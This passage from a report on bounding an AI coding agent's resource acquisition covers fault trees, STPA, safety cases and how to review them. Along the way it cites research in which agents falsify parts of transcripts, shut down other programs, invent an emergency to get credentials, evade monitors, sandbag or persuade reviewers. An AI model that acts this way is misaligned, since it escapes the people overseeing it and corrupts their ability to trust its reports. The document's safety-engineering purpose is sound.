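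Better monitoring could improve these figures. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records of its incidents, those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. The live-blocking results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the monitors had to find.

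The agent's own records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that the falsified passages were easily spotted tests. Still, the coding agent's owners would do better to base their alerts on the cloud provider's billing data than on the agent's account of its work.

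The company should set D to true for any route that can supply the whole $10,000 at once. For slower routes, it can use a lower value if it has run drills that include the decision to stop the agent.

### Scoring motive, ability and evasion together

The evidence for M, S and D comes mostly from different models in different settings. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measured something close to all three on the same 13 models. Their three factors are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They divided these into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking and deception, tested the aspects with 29 tasks and multiplied the results:

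score = motive × capability × evasion

The multiplication works like an AND gate, since a score of zero on any factor makes the total zero. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted anything by running each model through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved a harmful aim and a second AI model monitoring it missed this. In one failure, Gemini 3 Pro was short of memory on a shared machine and shut down other programs to free some. In another, MiniMax-M2.5 cited an emergency to get a login token from an agent with wider access. If a second agent approved the coding agent's budget, the coding agent could use the same tactic on it.

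Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was strong, at 0.84, but with only 13 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The scores were worse at predicting how a particular model would do in a particular scenario, with a correlation of 0.57. Some of the agreement is to be expected, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario from the same aspects that the tasks measure, and some of the prompts pushed the model towards the harmful aim.

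The separate factors are more informative than the total. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often because it scored higher on evasion. Most models could tell when they were being monitored (average score 0.71), but they scored only 0.21 for sabotage. Letting Qwen models reason before answering raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues had found that reasoning made Qwen models less likely to start too many copies, so the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the behaviour being measured.

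The company shouldn't enter these scores in its tree as probabilities. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, but no model scored above 0.17. The framework also has no factor for permissions or spending limits. A model that scored 0.17 and has no credentials could be much safer than one that scored 0.06 and has an unlimited key. The scores are better suited to choosing between two models that would do the job equally well.

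### Which events to treat as certain

The evidence supports different treatment for each event in the coding agent's tree:

| Event | Treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| P, a usable credential | True | The company supplied the key |
| M, seeking or accepting resources | True | None |
| S, making $10,000 online | True | The model is recent |
| D, nobody stops it in time | True | Drills may justify a lower value for slow routes |
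| N, open internet | Unlikely | The company checks the network from inside every day |
| L, spending limit fails | Unlikely | The company tests the limit regularly |
| H, a person hands resources over | Unlikely | The company restricts requests |

With P, M and S true, the equation for the tree becomes

T = D·(L + N + H)

and with D true as well,

T = L + N + H

Any one of the three remaining events is now enough to cause the top event. Because M is now certain, L should be about 0.04, the earlier figure for an agent that keeps trying to overspend. If H is 0.02 and the company assumes an illustrative 0.01 for N, the probability of the top event is about 7% per deployment, compared with 0.015% in the first estimate for the same configuration. The spending limit accounts for more than half of the new figure, so the company should start by backing it up with an overall cap.

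## Checking what the tree assumes and leaves out

The 7% estimate applies to the deployment as the company described it on the first day. If the tree is missing a route the agent could take, or somebody widens the agent's permissions in the second week, the estimate doesn't describe the running agent. The company therefore needs a register of assumptions, which lists everything that must stay true for the bound to hold, how to check each item and who checks it.

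Nuclear analysts keep similar lists. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2020) gives ten assumptions behind its fault tree for a digital system that shuts down a reactor. One is that nobody is bypassing, maintaining or repairing the system. The company can't make that assumption, because engineers are most likely to switch off a spending limit during such work.

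| Assumption | What could break it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The system boundary is where the drawing puts it | A programmer runs the agent's script on a laptop that holds other keys | Follow the agent's output to every machine that runs it |
| Every route is in the tree | Nobody thought of one | Have a second team search with a different method |
| Permissions stay as recorded | A temporary exception becomes permanent | Compare the live settings with the record every day |
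| The model's abilities don't grow | The supplier updates the model | Fix the version and retest after any change |
| Every event either happens or doesn't | A limit works, but a day late | Put an amount and a time into the event's wording |

The register should also list the assumption that events are independent wherever the company multiplies their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the analyst's confidence in it, so that people can see which assumptions are threatened by news. Participants in their workshop generally thought that reviews on a fixed schedule were not enough, and that such news, for example the release of a much more capable model, should also trigger a review.

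Each assumption also needs a named owner. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examined AI developers' published safety policies and related documents, and found several controls with no specific person responsible for them, including the power to pause or restrict a model. The documents named someone who could widen a deployment before a full audit, but nobody who could narrow one. The developers may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly.

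### Checking each assumption

The company drew its boundary around the code, the test machine, the build service and the cloud account, but the agent's work can be used outside it. If a programmer runs one of the agent's scripts on a laptop, the script acts with the programmer's authority. The company also stops counting after day 30, but a scheduled job that the agent set up could go on renting machines after that. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who want a manageable safety case may draw the boundary more tightly than the system's actual surroundings justify, and so leave out real risks.

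No test can prove that a list of routes is complete, but two teams working separately can estimate how many are missing. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 12 routes and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together, the teams have found 14 different routes, so about one is missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they think alike, they will find the same routes and overlook the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

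Permissions can drift even when each adjustment is reasonable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a pattern it calls "correlated control drift": exceptions pile up, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the review rules stay the same. These all weaken control, and the same pressures lie behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that the coding agent's spending limit and the overall cap above it each have a 4% chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail 0.16% of the time. If staff become lax about both and each chance doubles to 8%, both fail 0.64% of the time, four times as often. A daily count of exceptions, with their ages, would reveal the drift early.

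The company has already set M, S and D to true, so a more capable model can't make those events more likely. It could still find a flaw in the package service, which would make N true, or write a budget request that a manager finds harder to refuse, which would raise H. The risk can jump on the day the model changes, because staff tuned the monitors to the old one. An agent can also become more capable without a new model, such as by saving notes on what worked or getting a new tool. The company should repeat its network and approval tests after any such change. Wisakanto and colleagues caution that tests show only the least a system can do.

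A fault tree treats each event as yes-or-no, which causes problems mainly with timing. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) describes ordinary fault trees as "severely limited" in modelling timing and the interactions between components. This can make the tree overstate the risk. If the alert and the limit are each off for one random three-day stretch in the 30 days, they overlap only about 21% of the time, but a tree that records both as failed would count every such deployment as a breach. The tree can also understate the risk. A limit that takes effect 24 hours late lets through $240 if the agent is spending $10 an hour, and $12,000 if it is spending $500 an hour, yet an engineer might report in both cases that the limit worked. The company can prevent this by rewording L as "the agent gains more than $10,000 through the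 credential despite the limit".

### The case against fault trees

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considered using fault trees but rejected them because they trace a bad outcome to the failure of individual parts, and so miss hazards that arise when working parts interact. Fault trees also assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control gradually. The paper objects to putting numbers on loss of control as well, because there is no agreed way to break the pathways into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred to supply a base rate, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature.

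*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of harm without failure. An agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar using three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to the colleagues who were due to attend. All three tools worked and nobody attacked the system, so an analyst who asked only which tool could break would miss this hazard.

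The other half of the objection, about gradual loss of control, appears in the 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The essay treats loss of control as a process, often a vicious cycle, because an AI system can act on the monitors, managers and regulators meant to restrain it. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can fail in ways its designers never listed. They compare modelling one to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs.

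### Applying STPA to a grant of access

Leveson's work led to STPA, the main rival method, which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands. It has a picture of what it controls and a way of deciding what to do, and it relies on feedback to keep the picture accurate. For example, a competent programmer who wrongly believes that a key has a spending limit can make a dangerous decision even when all the equipment works.

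*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied STPA's four steps to a generic AI company, where one command was an engineer changing an agent's permissions. The hypothetical company can apply the same steps to the command "grant the agent access".

The first step is to name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is that the agent gains more than $10,000, and the hazard is that it holds permissions its current task doesn't need. Three constraints follow from this hazard. The company must keep permissions to the minimum for the task. If the agent has too many, the company must notice and withdraw them before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them, the company must undo the effects, which includes removing any accounts or credentials the agent created.

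In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. A manager sets the policy, a programmer grants access under it, the cloud provider's permission system carries out the grant, and the agent uses it. Feedback comes through access logs, cost reports and the agent's own requests. The drawing shows that the programmer learns what the agent needs mainly from the agent itself, which is a weakness.

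The third step asks how the command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities to consider:

| The command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent can't open a test database that its task depends on, so it looks for another way in |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe | The programmer picks a role that also lets the agent create new keys |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The key starts working on Monday, and its spending limit on Wednesday |
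| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The task ends, but the key still works a month later |

The company's fault tree could not have produced the first example, because in that tree withholding a permission can never make the top event more likely. In practice, withholding one can, because an agent that can't finish its task within its limits is more likely to go outside them. The analyst could represent this by making M depend on P, but would have to recognize the effect first.

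In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not work. There are four places to look:

- The programmer has the right information but decides badly. The narrow role takes two days to approve, while the broad one is available at once.
- The programmer decides on the basis of wrong information. The permission screen labels a role "test access", although it includes billing.
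- The decision is right but doesn't take effect. The programmer withdraws the agent's access, but the agent goes on using a token that the system issued earlier and that hasn't expired.
- The decision takes effect, but the system doesn't respond as expected. The key stops working, but the machines that the agent rented with it keep running and adding to the bill.

The company can take a precaution against each cause. It can make the narrow role quicker to get than the broad one, describe roles by what they allow, check whether old tokens still work after every withdrawal, and shut down rented machines when it disables the key. It can also configure keys not to work until they have a limit.

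### What the STPA studies found

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tested STPA on a published sketch of a safety case for an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might send secret code outside. STPA identified causes that unstructured analysis may miss. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because a project is urgent. In another, the agent persuades the human reviewer that its work is harmless. The sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison somewhat favors STPA, and Mylius doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed these causes.

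Mylius also responds to the complaint that STPA takes too much work. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing services. If they had done the analysis before launch, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* turns the method into a table of AI-specific causes that analysts can use as prompts. The paper notes that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard. The table also leaves out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify their own training, so a company with seven coding agents would need another source for hazards that arise when the agents work together.

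*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that delay could defeat a control that otherwise worked. In the monitoring it modelled, a person might look at a suspicious session about half an hour after it ended, and by then automated systems could have acted on the agent's output. The analysis relied on public documents, so it couldn't confirm that any of its hazards occur in practice. It also didn't rank the hazards, because a ranking without operating data would have implied more precision than the evidence supported.

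After identifying hazards, Doshi and colleagues turned each safety requirement into a rule that software outside the agent can enforce. A rule can forbid a sequence of actions, require one, allow one without asking the user, or make the agent ask first. For the calendar agent, one rule keeps private details out of emails to people who weren't invited to the event. A program then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. So far they have checked only a model of the agent, because they have yet to build the software that would enforce the rules.

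Language models now help with some of these analyses, which creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool. The hazards included someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis, and the tool emailing out a report that still contains errors it has detected. If the coding agent's company uses a language model to draft its tree, it should at least prevent the coding agent from editing the description the model works from.

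### Adding STPA's findings to the tree

The objection to fault trees is strongest when the top event is loss of control in general. The coding agent's top event is much narrower and has a clear trigger, which is the agent gaining more than $10,000 within 30 days. The analyst can use the record of permissions to divide the routes. There is no base rate for catastrophe, but the company can measure how often its own spending limit fails. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues favour narrow agents because the wider an agent's job, the harder it is to say precisely what it must never do.

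Fault trees can include events in which nothing breaks, so the claim that they cover only broken parts is also too strong. For example, an analyst can enter "the key starts working before its limit does" as what the NRC's handbook calls a command fault. The handbook has no procedure for finding such events, but STPA does.

Shorthill and colleagues combined the two methods for their reactor system. The idea came from HAZCADS, a method developed by the Electric Power Research Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. They first drew a fault tree of hardware failures only. Then they used STPA to find unsafe commands that the software and operators could give, and added these to the tree as basic events. Next they added common-cause failures for components that run the same software, and finally solved the tree for its minimal cut sets.

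In the complete system, the reactor would fail to shut down only if at least four events coincided. They then removed the manual controls and the separate backup system to assess the main protection system alone. It had 13 single points of failure, all common-cause failures. Five were in hardware and eight in software, and the original hardware tree would have left out those eight. The result depends on their assumption that components with the same function are identical, so a plant that used different software in each would have fewer single points of failure. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) later made the method part of a wider risk assessment.

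The coding agent's company can do the same with the unsafe grants it found. Suppose it has backed up the spending limit with an overall cap, so that both must fail before the agent can overspend. STPA turns up a case in which a programmer gives the agent an administrator role that can raise both. Call this event G, and let l and c be all other failures of the limit and the cap. Then

L·C = (l + G)·(c + G) = l·c + G

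If l and c each have a probability of 4%, the term l·c contributes 0.16%. If G has an illustrative probability of 1%, the total rises to about 1.16%, roughly seven times as much as l·c alone. STPA identified G, but the tree was needed to show that G accounts for most of the risk that remains once the cap is in place.

A fault tree can't contain a loop, and the coding agent may be part of one. If the script that sends spending alerts is in the code the agent edits, the agent can weaken a control meant to restrain it, as the essay on Leveson's book describes. The company can break that loop by moving the script out of the agent's reach, but it can't do the same for every gradual change, such as managers trusting the agent a little more after each successful deployment. Such changes may be small enough to ignore over 30 days, but the objection to fault trees still holds for a claim about many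 companies over several years.

### Searching by aspect

STPA starts from commands, so it may overlook a hazard that involves none of the commands in the drawing. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the system's features, which they call aspects. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI and sorts aspects into four groups: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances, and the areas of life the system could affect. For each aspect, the analyst asks whether harm could occur without it, how it might combine with other aspects, and what could go wrong if the system is good or bad at something. The analyst also traces paths forward from the aspects and backward from the harm.

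One of the coding agent's affordances is commenting on bug reports, which customers read, and one of its capabilities is persuasive writing. A customer who wants a bug fixed might give the agent a login to a cloud account to reproduce the problem. If the account is with the cloud provider the agent already connects to, that connection may be enough to use it. The company had thought of H as a manager approving a budget, and its limit on requests to managers doesn't cover customers. The analyst should split H into two events and add a control for the second, such as a filter that removes credentials from bug reports before the agent sees them.

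Asking about incompetence reveals different hazards. A careless agent might write a test script that rents a new machine after every failure and never releases the old ones, so the bill would keep growing even though the agent was seeking nothing for itself.

Wisakanto and colleagues also separate risks by who knows about them. Some are "unknown knowns", which people understand but the assessment has overlooked. For example, an engineer may know that the test machines share a network with the finance department but have never had a reason to mention it. The company can find such risks with little effort by showing the tree to the people who run its systems and asking what is missing.

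They express likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is no history from which to calculate exact values. Using such bands, the company would report a chance of between 1% and 10% instead of 7%.

### Coverage and validation

A company that has used all these methods still has no clear point to stop searching. Jackson and colleagues report that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established lists of attacks. Since any model includes only some of what could go wrong, many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing precautions, but it is weak support for a claim that the risk is below some threshold.

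Treating M and D as certain makes the company's 7% estimate too high, and any route missing from the tree makes it too low. The first error can't exceed seven percentage points, because the true probability can't be less than zero, but a missing route could make the top event almost certain.

Analysts usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens. Flood models can be compared with decades of records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. The workshop participants didn't resolve this difficulty, but they suggested partial checks, such as varying the inputs to see whether the same events remain the most important, or experimenting on single parts of the model. For example, the coding agent's company could send its managers improper budget requests without warning and compare the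 approval rate with its figure for H. It could also check whether its tree contains the path behind each incident other companies have reported.

The participants also saw value in building several models of the same risk, because there is no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or another method suits AI best. Even if the models give different estimates of a risk, the same precautions may reduce it in each. Suppose two analysts draw separate trees for the coding agent and estimate the risk at 2% and 10%, but the overall cap reduces the risk more than any other precaution in both trees. The company then has good reason to install the cap first, even though it doesn't know which estimate is more accurate.

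## Writing the safety case and reviewing it

The company now has a fault tree, estimates, test results and a register of assumptions, but an outsider given all of these would still struggle to tell whether the bound holds. The safety case connects them in an argument that other people can check. The argument has to be explicit because evidence, such as the tests of the spending limit, rarely proves a claim by itself.

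### Goal structuring notation

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which has six kinds of element:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the agent won't reach the open internet".
- A strategy explains how several smaller claims support a larger one.
- A solution points to evidence, such as a log of network tests.
- Context fixes what the words in a claim mean, for example which model version "the agent" refers to.
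- An assumption is something the argument takes as true without supporting it.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as why the analyst picked one strategy over another.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds a safety argument for an insulin pump using a six-step method devised by Tim Kelly of the University of York. The first step is to state the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The second is to define its terms. "Routine use" means use as the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The third is to choose a strategy, here to deal with each hazard in turn, and the fourth is to state what the strategy relies on, here the log of known hazards. The fifth is to write a smaller claim for each hazard in the log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The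 analyst repeats these steps for each smaller claim until it is specific enough for the sixth step, which is to cite the evidence.

Hawkins keeps the main argument short by moving two kinds of material into separate arguments. Reasons to trust the hazard log, such as the qualifications of the people who compiled it, go into a confidence argument. Evidence that people use the pump correctly goes into an operational argument, and some of that evidence won't exist until the pump is in use.

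### The coding agent's argument

The company's top claim is the opposite of its top event, with a probability attached:

> In one 30-day deployment, there is less than a 5% chance that the agent will control more than $10,000 in money or computing that nobody allotted to its task.

The context includes the model version, the permissions on the first day and the definition of control. The 5% is illustrative, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering a named "risk owner" either accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it. The risk owner should know that the claim covers only one deployment. At just under 5% each, twelve independent deployments in a year would have about a 44% chance of at least one breach.

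The company assumes that the agent seeks resources, can earn money online and escapes notice. It first has to show that the bound holds when nothing fails. Its evidence is the list of channels, which could supply a single agent with at most $2,140 beyond its $500 allotment while their limits work. The company then argues that each of the remaining minimal cut sets is unlikely, making a separate claim for each and using the overall cap and the hazards found with STPA. The estimates are illustrative.

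| Claim | Chance that it is false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The spending limit and the overall cap won't both fail | 0.16% | Regular attempts to exceed each one |
| Nobody will give the agent a role that can raise both | 1% | A daily comparison of live permissions with the record |
| The agent won't reach the open internet | 1% | Daily attempts to reach outside addresses from the test machine |
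| No manager will hand over resources | 2% | A limit of one request per deployment, and trial requests |
| No customer will give the agent a usable login | 0.5% | Tests of the filter on bug reports |

The chances add up to about 4.7%, just below the threshold. The case also needs a confidence argument that the list of cut sets is complete. If two teams searched separately and found 14 of an estimated 15 routes, the case should include a statement that one is probably missing.

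### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote one of the first detailed arguments of this kind for an AI model in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They used a simpler notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). They argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards.

The safety case first divides attacks into familiar and novel kinds. For familiar attacks, it describes the attacker, the method and the target. In the main example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. A developer needs to examine only the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Each attack then becomes a set of test tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden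 string of text. The model counts as safe if it can't raise the non-expert's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

The developer must also show that the testers brought out the model's full ability. To do this, testers try better prompts, add tools and train the model on examples until further effort brings little improvement. The developer must also rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, though Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

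The coding agent's company could use the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* to argue that its agent can't make $10,000 online. The easiest routes would include taking over a few poorly protected servers. But in the 2026 tests of self-replication, even a model from May 2025 gained control of the target server every time, so the argument would fail at its first step. The template advises that confidence in such an argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, because small doubts about the tests then matter more. The institute also expects arguments based on safeguards to keep relying on some claims of inability. For example, the coding agent's case claims that the agent won't reach the open internet, which depends on the agent being unable to break through the package service.

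Goemans and colleagues support the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks with evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues criticise this claim for resting directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument weakens the substance of the safety case as well as its notation, because monitoring supports a weaker claim, that the developer would notice a new kind of attack.

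Later templates allow more kinds of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes comparative arguments, which claim that a system is no riskier than whatever it replaces. These are useful where nobody can define a correct answer to test against, but the older system may never have been certified as safe. A company could truthfully say that its agent is no more likely to overspend than a contractor with the same key, yet not know how likely either is to overspend. The paper also covers models that a supplier updates outside the user's control, which the 2024 template doesn't address in detail.

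*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shifts attention from the model to the whole system in which it works. It has separate arguments about ethical trade-offs, the system and its controls, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. Most of the coding agent's case concerns keys, networks and managers, so it belongs in the argument about the system. A supplier's report on the model could support only a small part of the case.

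### The Nimrod case

A well-organised safety case can still be worthless. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

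The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. It left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed that hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led those who held it to see the safety case as paperwork.

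Some of the knowledge missing from the safety case was available. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from a valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft and re-enter through joints further aft. The safety case missed the danger this posed to the bay where the hot pipe ran. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the case, and that very few knew it existed.

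The coding agent's company could make the same mistake after six good months by leaving the customer route unexamined because no customer has ever sent a login. It would help if the analyst set each event in the fault tree to true until the corresponding claim in the safety case had evidence. A claim without evidence would then make the top claim fail, however long the agent had behaved well.

### The charge of confirmation bias

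Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA, thinks carelessness is only part of the problem. According to Hawkins, one of her main charges is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. She also objects that companies often write the case after they have finished the design, when nobody wants to hear that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly warned that GSN starts from the desired conclusion and can become "a self-fulfilling prophesy". He had seen diagrams several yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort.

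On a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised another part of Leveson's argument, that a safety case can lead the regulator to think like the people who wrote it. Peter Ladkin (2014), replying in *The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the specialists who approve civil aircraft designs don't then suffer badly from the same bias. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor wrote that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and reported seeing no systematic bias among the assessors. These replies suggest that safety cases may be no worse than the alternatives. But they are impressions, though from experienced people, and an assessor who shares a bias would find it hard to notice.

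Hawkins accepts the danger and changes the procedure so that each time the writers add a level to the argument, they must look for reasons it might be wrong before going further. In the pump example, this search reveals that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the log. Hawkins has not yet tested the method on a large system. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is less hopeful and cites research showing that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. If so, the company can't rely on its writers to find all their own mistakes.

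### What a reviewer looks for

A defeater is a fact that would undo a claim or the support for it. Hawkins distinguishes two ways of challenging a claim. A rebuttal offers evidence that the claim is false. For the coding agent, this could be a record showing that the test machine reached an outside address last month. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Suppose the company supports its 2% figure for managers with 150 improper trial requests, all refused, which is about what the 3/n rule requires. If the managers guessed by the tenth request that these were tests, the other 140 refusals are weak evidence of how they would treat a real request.

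The writers can answer a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence or operational argument, or monitoring for signs that the challenge is correct. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of challenges that failed, so that later readers know somebody considered them. In this case, the company could replace the trial requests with a rule that needs less trust in managers, such as a fixed ceiling on what each can release.

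The reviewer should also check whether barriers could fail from the same cause. The case treats the spending limit and the overall cap as independent, with a 0.16% chance that both fail. If the reviewer found that both read the cloud provider's billing data, and that the data stop arriving in 1% of deployments, the total would rise from 4.7% to 5.7%, and the top claim would no longer be supported. The company would then need a second barrier that doesn't use billing data, such as the limit on how many machines the agent can rent.

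A stronger check is for the company to give a second team the same documents and ask it to argue the opposing case, that the agent will exceed $10,000. This team has an easier job because it needs to find only one route that works, while the company has to block every route. It also has a reason to look for problems that the writers might prefer to miss.

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues suggested something similar to having a second team attack the first team's argument, and called it a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But the proposal the ministry rejected has little in common with Clymer's except the name. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind people that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. The ministry's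 rejection of that proposal is weak evidence against using a second team.

The opposing team and the reviewer both need to be independent. A separate employer is clearly not enough, since QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser. Hawkins allows reviewers from inside the organisation if they took no part in writing the case. For the coding agent, that excludes the programmers who chose its permissions and any manager whose project would stop if the review went badly. It should also exclude another copy of the language model that drafted the case, since the copy is likely to overlook the same things. Reviewers also need time and skill. The aviation authority's manual, drawing on an article by Kelly, warns that organisations often train people to write safety cases but neglect the different skills needed to criticise them.

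### Whether safety cases are worth writing

AI researchers disagree about how much safety cases will help. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 work on them, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking, because writing a case makes researchers consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects the opposite, because people who have to argue that a model is safe may reason badly about whether it is. He also doubts that companies would slow down if they couldn't make a convincing case. Both now prefer that developers publish reports of the risks they have found, which Clymer considers less work and easier to get through American politics. Others reply that a developer who wants to release a system should have to explain why it is safe enough.

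A risk report on the coding agent could contain the same table and the same 4.7%, but it wouldn't have to include a judgment on whether 4.7% is acceptable, and nobody would have to stop the deployment if the figure rose to 5.7%. People are therefore more likely to be candid in a risk report, but a safety case is more useful to someone who has the power to refuse deployment.

Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases done badly. They say a good one gathers evidence about risk from the start of development, so collecting evidence and writing the case are the same work. The usual reason for adopting safety cases is that they have worked in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this reason no longer holds if AI researchers leave out the methods those industries use. As an example of their approach, they sketch a GSN argument covering deceptive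 alignment (a model hiding its real aims) and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, they cite controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from existing research papers rather than one real system, so the sketch shows how an argument could be organised but not that anyone could complete it.

Sujan and colleagues found that the record in other industries is uncertain. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) support safety cases but concede the same point in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. They point out that most safety work lacks evidence that it works, because its effects are so hard to measure. They would rather ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances, since money spent on a safety case can't be spent on something else. The company can apply that test on a small scale. If writing the case led it to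 find the shared billing data or the administrator role, the work was probably worthwhile. The company should suspect that the case is only paperwork if it changed nothing about the agent's permissions or limits.

### When to reopen the case

Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases "languish on shelves" once someone has approved them. The coding agent's case could be out of date within a day, so the company should list in advance what will reopen it:

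| Change | What it may undo | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new permission | The first-day record and the cut sets | Set the house events again, solve the tree and retrace the agent's reach |
| A new model version | Every test that involved the old model | Repeat the network and approval tests |
| More agents | The total from all channels | Add up the channels for all of them |
| An incident, at this company or elsewhere | An estimate, or the claim that the list of routes is complete | Check whether the tree contains that path |

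Adding agents can invalidate the safety case even if each has identical, carefully reviewed permissions, because their spending limits add up unless a cap covers their combined spending.

Hawkins notes that the company may need to restrict or stop the system while somebody works out what a change means. Goemans and colleagues ask for written procedures for revising the case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. They identify developers' strong incentives not to shut a model down as the weak point. The coding agent's company can make the decision easier by making it in advance. For example, the cloud key could stop working automatically whenever the live permissions differ from the record, and start working again only when the reviewer agrees.

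### Legal requirements

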